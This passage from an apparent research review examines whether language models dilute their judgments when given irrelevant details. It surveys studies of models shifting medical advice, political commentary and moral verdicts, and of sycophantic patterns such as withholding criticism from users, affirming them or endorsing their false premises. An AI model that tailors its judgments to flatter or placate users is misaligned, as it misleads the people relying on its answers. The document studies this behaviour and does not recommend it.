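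Every version also needs several wordings, with the detail sometimes before the study hours and sometimes after. Repeating an identical prompt is not enough. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, as Atwell and colleagues did for their single-answer method. The model then appears to have no noise because it gives nearly the same answer each time, but a trivial rewording could still change that answer. In a small check on Llama 3.2 3B, Atwell and colleagues replaced "believes" with "is pretty sure", and the extra shift for the user was 0.86, compared with 0.59 for "thinks".

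### The source swap

The last part of the design keeps the detail fixed and changes only who supplies it. Researchers already do this with opinions and answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses templates in which the user, a friend, an expert or a reference work endorses the same option. In another of its prompts, a professor favors one option and the user favors a different one. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the user's claimed level of expertise hardly affected the models, so the researchers tested grammatical person instead by rewriting a first-person claim as a statement about a professor.

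Changing only the source takes care, because even a single word can affect the result. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) controls separately for the wording of an endorsement and its position in the prompt. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, the tendency to adopt a supposed past judgment depended on the word "your", not on the instruction "Note that" in the same prompt.

In the student example, the study hours would come from a school record in every version. The tennis detail could appear in the same record, in a remark by the user, or in a classmate's comment that the user passes on. If the source of the study hours also changed, a model that treats classmates as less reliable would give the useful fact less weight, and the result would look like dilution. Swapping witnesses caused a similar confusion in Madsen and colleagues' jury study. Doubts about the tennis detail matter less, since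 it is useless even if true.

Suppose that in the theft example a model's probability falls from 0.77 to 0.65 when the user mentions the useless clue, and to 0.70 when a police file does. The model loses 49% of its log-odds in the first case and 30% in the second. Most of the loss therefore occurs even without the user, and only the extra 19 points depend on who supplied the clue. As with GPT-4o-mini in BASIL, an experiment with only the user's version would have missed this distinction.

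The user's choice to mention the clue could itself be evidence, so the extra 19 points may not be deference. To rule this out, every version should state that a computer picked the detail at random. It also helps to run the no-information message with each source, because a model may be more willing to revise an answer when a user speaks again. Whether any remaining loss counts as sycophancy depends on the definition.

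With 40 details, two students, five wordings and ten versions of each combination, the experiment needs 4,000 different prompts. The ten versions are one shared baseline and three endings for each of the three sources. Even with repeated answers, the experiment is feasible, given that Jhang planned 23,400 for the main tests in *Hearsay or Fact?*.

### Getting a usable probability

All of this depends on the numbers that models report, and those numbers have faults that directly affect a test of dilution. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang measured several of these faults using 240 short scenes. Each scene came with a claim about it and two sentences written by people, one to make the claim more likely and one to make it less likely. Across 15 model configurations, the sentences moved estimates in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average.

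But in the two small models that Jhang ran locally, between 16% and 29% of the sentences left the reported probability unchanged, even though each was supposed to matter. Jhang suggests that models tend to report a few round numbers, so a small change disappears when the old and new estimates round to the same figure. Rounding can also exaggerate a change. If a model's estimate falls from 0.78 to 0.77 but it answers in steps of 0.05, it will report 0.80 and then 0.75, which looks like a loss of 21% of its log odds.

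Extreme answers cause worse problems. In seven configurations that Jhang examined closely, 14% to 42% of single estimates were at or below 5% or at or above 95%. A model that already answers 100% can't go higher when it reads stronger evidence, and its log odds are infinite, so the share lost is undefined. Researchers often cap the answers to avoid this, but the choice of cap affects the result. If 100% counts as 99.5%, a fall to 90% is a loss of 58%, and if it counts as 99.9%, the same fall is a loss of 68%. Small changes in probability near the extremes are also large in log odds, so a fall from 99% to 98% counts as larger than a fall from 77% to 65%. The simplest precaution is to use evidence weak enough that the correct answer lies between about 20% and 80%.

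Another possible solution is to ask for several estimates at once. Jhang had models give five probabilities, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. Extreme answers became rarer in every configuration, but the small models also became less responsive to the evidence. OLMo-2-7B's average movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 18.6 to 10.7. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear loss of responsiveness.

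A format that makes a model respond less to all information will also make it respond less to useless details, which could be mistaken for fixing the dilution effect. Jhang therefore recommends testing information that should move an estimate alongside information that shouldn't. Measuring the share lost partly avoids this problem, because the share stays the same if a format shrinks all the log odds by the same proportion. But averaging five estimates won't necessarily shrink them that way.

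*Hearsay or Fact?* can't show which format is more accurate, because its sentences have a known direction but no known strength. The other paper, on repeated estimates, used problems with exact answers. In one set of tests on four models, Jhang found an average error of 5.05 points for a single direct estimate. The error fell to 0.76 when the models worked through the arithmetic first, but rose to 7.75 with five unweighted estimates and to 10.51 with five weighted ones. In a separate set of tests, asking for an answer on an unfamiliar scale, such as 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100, also raised the error, by 7 to 12 points.

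The answer format can reduce one model's measured reaction to irrelevant information and increase another's. Jhang showed models a number, said to come from an unrelated random generator, before asking them to estimate a quantity. The number was 1.5 times too high or too low. On the index used, 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to it. With single estimates, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b about 0.04. With five weighted estimates, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20.

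The wording that introduces a fact also affects how far a model's estimate moves. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang introduced each new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. It also made some estimates move in the wrong direction. For example, a Gemma 4 model gave an estimate of 80% for a claim about two college football players in a game. It lowered the estimate to 0% when it was told that the players were ten years old, but raised it to 100% when it was told that someone had said so. In a source swap, "she plays tennis" and "a classmate said that she plays tennis" therefore differ in wording as well as source. The fairest comparison uses the same construction in every version, such as "the record says", "I can tell you" and "a classmate says".

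BASIL reports an even sharper reversal in Llama 3.2 1B. When asked for a percentage, the model moved its answer by 1.161 towards the user's opinion. When asked how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome, it moved its answer by 0.802 away from that opinion. The two sets of prompts also differed slightly in how they presented the evidence, but a researcher who had used only one set would have drawn a confident conclusion about this model that the other contradicts. Researchers testing for dilution should elicit probabilities in at least two ways and treat a result that appears in only one as provisional.

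## How models react to irrelevant details about the case

No published study appears to have run the classic dilution experiment on language models, although *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarized Tetlock and Boettger's grade task for AI researchers. Jhang's short scenes include no irrelevant sentences, but researchers could add some to test the effect directly. The existing evidence comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

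Most of those experiments measure something other than dilution. Some show that irrelevant details push a model's answers in a particular direction, and others show only that models make more mistakes.

A test that counts right and wrong answers can miss dilution. If an irrelevant detail lowers a model's estimated probability that a patient has appendicitis from 0.8 to 0.65, the model still answers "yes" when asked whether the patient has it, so its score doesn't change. Accuracy can also understate how many answers change. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), irrelevant text changed 38% of Llama-3's answers and 48% of Mistral's, but accuracy changed only modestly.

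### Tests that ask for a probability

Li and Rui (2024) come closest to a direct test in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They told models that psychologists had described 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, and that Jason's description was picked at random from these. The models then gave the probability that Jason was a computer scientist. Another version reversed the proportions. One of the descriptions was uncharacteristic of either field, so the right answers for it were 0.75 in the first version and 0.25 in the second.

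The last column of the table shows the earlier measure of lost evidence, calculated from both versions together. It compares the gap between the two estimates, in log odds, with the gap that the proportions alone imply.

| | Estimate when most are computer scientists | Estimate when most are in the humanities | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0–1% |
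| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.27 | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| People (proportions of 70% and 30%) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 52% |

The human figures come from older experiments about lawyers and engineers. People given a worthless description moved their estimates about halfway back to even odds, while four of the six models correctly ignored it. Gemini's answers moved slightly towards even odds in both versions. Mistral's average answer moved to 0.5 in one version and did not change in the other. This pattern could equally be a mixture of dilution and a pull towards computer science.

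This is good evidence that a useless description doesn't necessarily weaken a model's estimate. But the useful information was a percentage, so a model could have gotten the right answer by copying it. In the grade task, the useful information is a description, and the model has to judge how much 31 hours of study matters.

Models did much worse in the same experiment when they had to weigh the description against the proportions. When Jason was described as resembling a computer scientist, GPT-4o put the probability that he was one at 0.78 if most of the professors were computer scientists and 0.74 if most were not. However strongly the description suggests a computer scientist, Bayes' rule requires the odds in those two versions to differ by a factor of 9. For this description, the six models' odds differed by factors of only 1.2 to 2.6. Asking a model to "compute" the probability instead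 of to "indicate" it could be enough to make it apply Bayes' rule.

Li and Rui argue that the models were judging by resemblance. They tested this further with a description of a graduate student, Adam, who sounded like a student of agricultural and veterinary science, the rarest of three possible fields. When asked separately how probable the description was for students inside and outside a field, the models gave answers that implied a likelihood ratio near 1, so by their own figures the description was nondiagnostic. Yet their estimates of Adam's field closely followed their ratings of how much he resembled a student in each one, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 in five models.

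Adam's description pulled the estimates towards one particular field. This still bears on dilution, because Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley used resemblance to explain the effect in people. But Li and Rui did not add useless details to a description that already suggested a particular field, so we can only guess whether such details would weaken a model's estimate.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether irrelevant text changes a model's confidence. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from three collections and had the models state their confidence in each answer. They presented some questions alone and others with a passage that belonged to a different question in the same collection.

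| Model and questions | Confidence, question alone | Confidence, irrelevant passage | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.851 | 0.714 | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.827 | 0.690 | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 0.740 | 0.765 | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.925 | 0.861 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.915 | 0.878 | 94.0% | 93.5% |
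| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 0.924 | 0.890 | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Confidence fell in five of the six rows, which looks like dilution of what the model already knew, but two of those drops mainly reflect lost accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy on science and trivia fell by about as much as its confidence, and a model that answers less accurately should be less confident. GPT-4o's trivia answers are clearer evidence of dilution, because its average confidence dropped by almost 4 points even though it got only one more question wrong out of 200.

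The result depends partly on how confidence is measured. Confidence also tended to fall when Kim and colleagues measured it from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but not when they estimated it from repeated answers.

The kind of irrelevant text also mattered. Confidence and accuracy changed less when the passage came from a completely different collection, such as an arithmetic solution placed before a science question. Similarly, Hilton and Fein found that people's stereotypes weakened more after "pseudorelevant" details than after plainly useless ones. Tests that use obviously unrelated filler may therefore underestimate how strongly models react to the details users mention.

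In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a helpful passage raised GPT-4o's confidence on science questions from 0.925 to 0.986. A standard dilution experiment would add an irrelevant passage to the helpful one to see whether confidence fell, but they did not test that combination. Both this experiment and Li and Rui's used models that were at least two years old by late 2026.

### Cases that seem less settled

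Newer models show a related weakness even when they are not asked for a probability. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify when the facts in a medical case are enough to settle a question in *When to Stop Asking*. Their cases use 15 scoring systems that doctors apply to decisions such as whether to prescribe a treatment.

One of these, the CHADS₂ score, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each count for one point, and an earlier stroke counts for two. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so they are at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If a patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and their age and stroke history are missing, their total could be anything from 1 to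 4, so they may or may not be at high risk.

Each of 120 pairs contained one settled case and one open case, and both cases were missing the same number of facts. The model had to pick the settled one. Watanabe and colleagues then added a short irrelevant sentence to one case, for example that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis. A physician checked that none of these sentences hinted at anything that counts toward the score.

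Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34.2% of the original pairs. The error rate rose to 47.5% when the irrelevant sentence was in the settled case and fell to 26.7% when it was in the open case. Both changes occurred because the model was less likely to call a case settled once it contained an irrelevant sentence.

This is why the result resembles dilution more closely than an ordinary drop in accuracy would. The two error rates average 37.1%, only about 3 points higher than without the sentence. A study that added irrelevant text to either case at random and reported only accuracy would have shown a small drop. Watanabe and colleagues kept the two positions separate and found that the errors tended towards treating the evidence as insufficient.

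The shift is the error rate when the irrelevant text is in the open case minus the error rate when it is in the settled case. A negative number means the model avoided whichever case had the irrelevant text. The table gives the shift in percentage points for one added sentence and for enough irrelevant text to make the case about four times as long.

| Model | One sentence, no reasoning | One sentence, most reasoning | Four times as long, no reasoning | Four times as long, most reasoning |
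|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −20.8 | 0.0 | −23.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −16.7 | −0.8 | −34.2 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −35.8 | −10.0 | −68.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −34.2 | +2.5 | −66.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −19.2 | −4.2 | −56.7 | −7.5 |

All five models avoided the padded case when they answered without reasoning, and more padding made the shift larger. With the most reasoning available, the shift disappeared in GPT-5.5 and shrank greatly in most other comparisons, though Claude Opus 4.5 still showed a statistically significant shift with the longer texts. More reasoning does not protect models from irrelevant material in every task. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when prompts contained distractors.

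Length alone can't explain the pattern. Watanabe and colleagues also added a relevant fact of about the same length, chosen so that the open case stayed open, and it had the opposite effect. When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning, adding a relevant fact to the open case raised its error rate from 34.2% to 52.5%, because the model now tended to mistake that case for the settled one. Reasoning reduced this error much less in the other four models than in GPT-5.5.

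A model would make both mistakes if it judged a case by the proportion of the text that was relevant. An extra relevant fact raises that proportion, and an irrelevant sentence about osteoarthritis lowers it. This would resemble the averaging explanation of human dilution, which also predicts that each additional irrelevant detail weakens the judgment further. Watanabe and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a model could instead have learned to associate wordy cases with unclear ones.

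This result does not establish dilution, because the models never estimated anyone's risk of stroke. A model could call the padded case less settled and still give the patient the same probability of being at high risk. The researchers also presented the cases in pairs, partly because comparison exaggerates superficial preferences and so makes a bias easier to detect. They have not tested whether the shift appears when a model judges one case alone, as it would for most users. A next step is to present each case separately, ask for the probability that the patient is at high risk, and see whether mentioning the osteoarthritis moves that probability towards the middle.

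### Patient messages

Medical advice is where irrelevant features of a message have attracted the most attention. In 2025 Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote patients' messages without intentionally changing their medical content. They made nine kinds of change:

- swapping the patient's gender, or removing references to it
- adding uncertain language, such as "maybe" and "kind of"
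- adding colorful language, such as "wow" and "really"
- adding exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces
- putting the whole message in lowercase or in capitals

Most of these change how the message is written without adding a new fact about the patient, unlike the tennis in the student example. The researchers tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions on Reddit, after the researchers removed conditions that depend on sex. Another model extracted from each reply whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or some other resource.

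A model's answers vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers ran the original messages several times and counted only the change beyond that variation. The table gives some of the results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home when clinicians advised against it |
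|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

In the researchers' averages across all the changes to the cases, the share of advice that changed in any direction rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share that changed from seeking care to managing at home rose by about 5. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions", but that range describes changes in either direction, and the increase in advice to stay at home was smaller.

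The models' advice also shifted in one direction. Dilution would have moved their judgments towards the middle, so patients with serious problems would have received less care and patients with minor ones more. Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, although the models wrongly withheld care more often. Other errors must therefore have become rarer, as one would expect if the models had become more likely to send patients home regardless of how serious their problems were. Yes-or-no answers can't show whether the models also became less sure of their advice.

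Some of the changes may also have been relevant. A patient who writes "I think I maybe have chest pain" has given weaker evidence of chest pain than one who writes "I have chest pain", and a careful reader might respond differently. Extra spaces or lowercase letters don't justify a different response in this way. A small Llama model made the gender and tone changes, so a few messages may also have lost or gained medical content despite the researchers' checks.

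In a separate test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 medical exam and dermatology cases. Seven of the nine changes reduced their accuracy by about 7 points. The loss was 7.5 points when the models read the written case and between 6.9 and 7.6 points in formats based on a conversation with a simulated patient. Conversation made little difference in this test, although MIT News describes the inconsistencies as more pronounced in conversation. The test measured only accuracy, so it could not detect weaker judgments.

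### How people respond to the same messages

MIT News also reported that, in follow-up work, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. The group's published comparison supports a narrower claim. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions of 36 medical students with those of four models on the three questions about home care, visits and resources. The comparison did not score either group for accuracy, and it included only the changes to gender and tone.

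The researchers measured stability using mutual information, which here shows how well the decision about an original message predicts the decision about its altered version. It was higher for the students than for the models in nearly every comparison. The researchers concluded that gender and tone influence models more than they influence people.

That conclusion is less secure because mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. The models almost never advised managing at home and almost always recommended extra resources. A model that says "yes" to 2 messages out of 100, and gives the same answers after the messages change, is perfectly stable, but its mutual information is only about 0.10 because its answers vary so little. A student who says "yes" half the time and changes one answer in ten, equally often in each direction, is less stable but scores higher, at about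 0.37.

This does not show that the models were stable, and the earlier experiment found many changes in advice. A fair comparison with people would need cases on which both groups give a mixture of answers. Asking for probabilities would also be better, because they could reveal a shift that leaves the final decision unchanged.

A different kind of change affected the students more than it did the models. When GPT-4 turned the original cases into a conversation and then summarized the patient's side of it, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and extra resources about 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations stayed much the same. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down medical details. If so, the students were responding to lost evidence, not to an irrelevant feature of the text.

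More recent models may handle awkward messages better. *MedDialBench* (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with simulated patients. Diagnostic accuracy did not fall when patients expressed themselves badly but supplied the same information. It fell by up to 9.9 points when patients withheld information, and by up to 22.4 points when they made things up. Invented symptoms are misleading evidence, so the errors they cause are different from dilution. The result suggests that poor expression now has little effect on accuracy, but does not show whether it still lowers a model's confidence or biases its advice in one direction.

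### Padding in legal questions

People who represent themselves in court often bury the important facts in a long story. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) tested whether models cope with this. They padded 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions, with sentences describing beautiful scenery. The padding contained no numbers, legal terms or instructions.

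In one design, the whole question appeared between two blocks of text describing scenery, each 10 or 30 sentences long. In another, two sentences of scenery separated every sentence of the question and every answer option, so the model had to keep picking the question out of the description. The researchers removed the line breaks from the padded text so that the layout wouldn't show where the question was.

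Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) and report that both designs generally reduced accuracy. Some models were affected more than others, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin expect realistic padding to reduce accuracy more, since scenery is easy to tell apart from a legal problem. Kim and colleagues' results with passages from related and unrelated fields support this expectation.

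With only 100 questions, though, a model that gets half right has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Comparing the same questions with and without padding is more precise, but changes in ranking among three similar models could easily be due to chance. The missing line breaks may also have caused part of the loss if the original questions kept theirs. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions from it.

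They call their method "context dilution", which is easily confused with the psychological effect, but their padding dilutes the text, and they measure the number of correct answers. *Security Knowledge Dilution in Large Language Models* uses the word in a similar way. In 400 programming tasks, GPT-4 included 47% fewer security features in its code after 40,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant technical material. That loss is large and worrying, but the tasks involve no judgment that could move towards the middle.

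A legal test of dilution could instead have a model estimate how likely a tenant is to recover her deposit, given an inspection report that strongly supports her, with and without a sentence saying she has lived in the city for six years. The test would add the same sentence to the case of a second tenant, whose report counts against her. The added text could stay short because the test would measure whether it weakens the report's influence, rather than whether the model can still find the report.

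### Arithmetic with irrelevant sentences

Much of the concern about irrelevant details began with school arithmetic. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to word problems, which *GSM-SEM* (2026) says significantly reduced accuracy even for the best models of the time. A 2024 test used clauses that seem relevant to the calculation. In a problem of this kind, a baker makes 40 rolls, 5 of them smaller than average, and sells 25. The correct number left is 15, but a model that subtracts the small rolls answers 10.

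*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the 2024 test to find out what causes the errors. It paired each misleading clause with a harmless one that contained the same number but gave no reason to use it. The harmless clauses reduced accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 points when they worked through the problem first. The misleading clauses reduced it by roughly 10 points in both cases. Filler without numbers had no detectable effect.

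Models in this newer arithmetic test coped with extra text itself, but had most trouble with text that resembled a step in the solution. A model that subtracts the small rolls gives the irrelevant detail a role in the calculation and reaches a definite wrong answer, rather than becoming less certain of the right one, much as one of Tetlock and Boettger's participants did when deciding that a cheerful student must be superficial.

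## Whether reacting to irrelevant details counts as sycophancy

Subtracting the small rolls in an arithmetic problem is a mistake, but hardly a sycophantic one, because nobody wants the wrong number of rolls. The word is more tempting when a user mentions an irrelevant detail in conversation and the model's judgment changes. The argument for using it has three premises:

1. Sycophancy is adapting a judgment to the user without an evidential reason.
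2. An irrelevant detail gives no evidential reason to change a judgment.
3. When a user's irrelevant detail changes a model's judgment, the cause is either that the user supplied it or what it reveals about the user.

If all three are true, the change is sycophancy.

### Where the argument can fail

"Adapting to the user" can mean moving a judgment towards what the user believes, wants or would enjoy hearing, or, more broadly, letting the judgment depend on the user in some way. The third premise shows only that the model's judgment depends on the user, so the conclusion follows only if the definition uses the broader sense.

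Suppose a model lowers its estimate of a student's chances whenever the person asking is left-handed. This is sycophancy in the broad sense, because the user's handedness is no evidence about the student, but not in the narrow sense, because left-handed people have no reason to want a lower estimate. Everyday use of the word follows the narrow sense. People would call a waiter a sycophant for praising whatever wine a customer picks, but not for mixing up orders whenever a customer mentions the weather.

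The second premise is true by definition if "irrelevant" means nondiagnostic. It is harder to apply to real users because their decision to mention something can itself be evidence, and a fact about the user can change which answer is correct. For example, a user's age affects whether she should take up sprinting, though not whether a bridge is safe.

The third premise is a causal claim, so testing it requires experiments. It already looks doubtful when the irrelevant details are facts about the case. Watanabe and colleagues found that models reacted to a mother's osteoarthritis in written medical cases, where no patient or worried relative was speaking. Even if the user does make a difference, that may explain only part of the change, such as the extra 19 points in the earlier theft example.

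### What the definitions include

Most tests of sycophancy measure whether a model agrees with an opinion the user has stated. By that definition, reacting to an irrelevant detail, such as a mention of tennis, can't be sycophantic because the detail isn't an opinion.

That definition also misses some clear cases of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong". A model that replies "You did what is right for you" contradicts the user's stated belief but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did.

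Social sycophancy doesn't fit the tennis example well either. If the user is asking about somebody else, the estimate doesn't affect the user's self-image. If the student herself is asking, a model protecting her self-image would raise the estimate whether she works 3 hours a week or 31. But dilution raises the estimate for the student who works 3 hours and lowers it for the one who works 31.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition of sycophancy with three conditions. The user must express a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves. The model must move towards it, and that move must compromise accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. To test the third condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest advisor would have said something materially different.

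An honest advisor would have kept the student's probability at 0.75, so dilution clearly makes the answer worse. The other two conditions are that the user has a view and that the model moves towards it. Dilution can meet both even when the user hasn't stated a view, because Li, Barry and colleagues allow the user's assumption to be implicit and count a model as moving towards it if the model accepts it without examination. A user who mentions tennis may be assuming that tennis matters. A model that gives it weight for that reason has accepted a false assumption from the user, which they call "premise endorsement".

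This is probably the best argument for calling dilution sycophancy, but it applies only when the user assumes that tennis matters and the model gives it weight because of that assumption, not just because it appears in the prompt.

A broader definition counts any change in judgment caused by who is asking. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. Drawing on a 1966 theory of ingratiation, they measure the gap between a model's independent evaluation and what it tells the user. A gap could also mean that the model is harsher when answering the user, which isn't ingratiation. The researchers avoid confusing the two by reporting harsher and more favorable answers separately.

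If "sycophancy" covered every judgment that depends on the user, it would include giving worse advice to people who type in lowercase. Li, Barry and colleagues warn that findings become hard to compare when one term covers loosely related behaviors. The behaviors would also need different remedies, since training a model to disagree more wouldn't help it ignore a user's lowercase typing.

OpenAI addresses sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to push back politely instead of saying yes to everything, and not to let a user's phrasing change the facts in an answer to an objective question.

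The rule about phrasing applies to more than agreement and comes closest to covering the tennis example. Strictly, though, it is about wording, and a remark about tennis adds a new fact. OpenAI also lets some defaults change with context, including what the model knows about the user. In its example, a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

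In Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith treat sycophancy mainly as a threat to users' wellbeing. They write that Claude should avoid it, and should avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They distinguish helpfulness from pleasing the user, and they rule out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike. A model that lowers its estimate from 0.75 to 0.65 because of an irrelevant detail about tennis gives a worse answer, but it doesn't lie to comfort the user.

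These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that increased sycophancy, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

### Political identity and emotional state

Four recent studies are relevant to the third premise, but they test what happens when a model is given information about the user rather than an irrelevant detail about the case.

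In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 news items about American policy, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts gave only the user's political identity, drawn from nine groups such as "Committed Conservatives". Others gave only a first-person opinion, and the rest gave both or neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

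All 13 models shifted towards the position expected of the user's group. The size of a model's reaction to the user's identity poorly predicted the size of its reaction to the user's opinions. The table shows the gap between each model's comments for right-leaning and left-leaning users, and the same gap for right-leaning and left-leaning opinions.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
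| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's answers moved furthest when the prompt gave only the user's group, but moved slightly away from opinions the user stated. Across all 13 models, those that reacted more to the user's group tended to react less to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). A test based only on stated opinions would have made Kimi look resistant to sycophancy.

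The result supports the idea that details about a user can change a model's answer even when the user hasn't stated an opinion. But a user's political group strongly suggests what they think about politics, so it is more like an unstated opinion than an irrelevant detail such as playing tennis.

The models may also have been responding to a stereotype of the user's group rather than to the user's stated views. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right. A flatterer would have had no reason to guess this user's views from their group, or to contradict the opinion they had just expressed.

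The prompt could have encouraged this. It described a user's background and instructed the model to give an opinion for that user without mentioning the background. A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to write for that reader, or even in that reader's voice. Fu and colleagues noticed a sign that models were writing in the reader's voice. Six models shifted less for the most conservative group than for a more moderate one, and the affected comments discussed the group from outside instead of "speaking from inside the persona". If some of the other comments were role-play, they are weak evidence that the models were trying to please the user.

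Whatever its cause, the bias could be hard for a user to spot. The judges found that 18% of comments treated one side as the only defensible one when the prompt didn't describe anyone. That share rose to 38% when the prompt stated an opinion, but only to 30% when it gave an identity. A user who hasn't given an opinion also has less reason to suspect that the model is tailoring its answer.

The study of emotional context by Li, Menon and colleagues looked at personal conflicts instead. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave each post to seven models in two ways, once with a request to comment on "the narrator's actions" and once as the user's own message. They then counted how often a model that had criticized the narrator did not criticize the user.

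When the user was the author, the share of previously criticized posts that a model stopped criticizing ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama stopped criticizing 81 of 175 such posts, and it criticized only one of the 25 it had not criticized before. Random variation would not produce such a lopsided result.

However, the two conditions also differed in their instructions. The prompt about the narrator asked for an evaluation, while the user's message contained only the post. People on the forum usually want a verdict, so the request is often implicit, but the lack of an explicit request may explain some of the missing criticism.

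The next comparison avoids this problem by keeping the user's message the same and adding only a line about the user's mood to the system prompt, the background instructions a model reads before the conversation. Saying that the user had been lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. None of these moods affects whether the user behaved badly in the dispute.

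It is easy to see why a model might go easier on someone who is lonely, but less clear why it would do so for someone who is joyful. Perhaps any mention of feelings makes a model gentler, or perhaps any extra sentence about the user does. The study can't separate these possibilities because it had no version with an unemotional detail, such as the user repainting the kitchen. Only the 5-point difference between loneliness and joy clearly depends on which emotion the user felt.

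The researchers also tested 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, and those results look more like dilution. When the user was sad, lonely, angry or distressed, models more often took no position. GPT-4o moved from disagreement to no position 63.2 points more often when the user had been angry. Li, Menon and colleagues call this "evasive sycophancy", since an evasive answer spares the user some criticism.

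A more neutral answer can therefore please a user who would have disliked the honest one. If this explained the shift toward neutral answers, the shift should occur only when the honest answer would be unwelcome. But for opinions that a model had partly agreed with, negative moods generally made full agreement less common too. Trying to please a distressed user would have led to more agreement. The moods may have made models less likely to take any position, which is closer to dilution than to flattery.

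### Conversation histories and user profiles

Chatbots increasingly have access to earlier conversations, which may contain hundreds of facts about a user that are irrelevant to the current question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which the user was in the wrong, according to Reddit's verdict on the original posts. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

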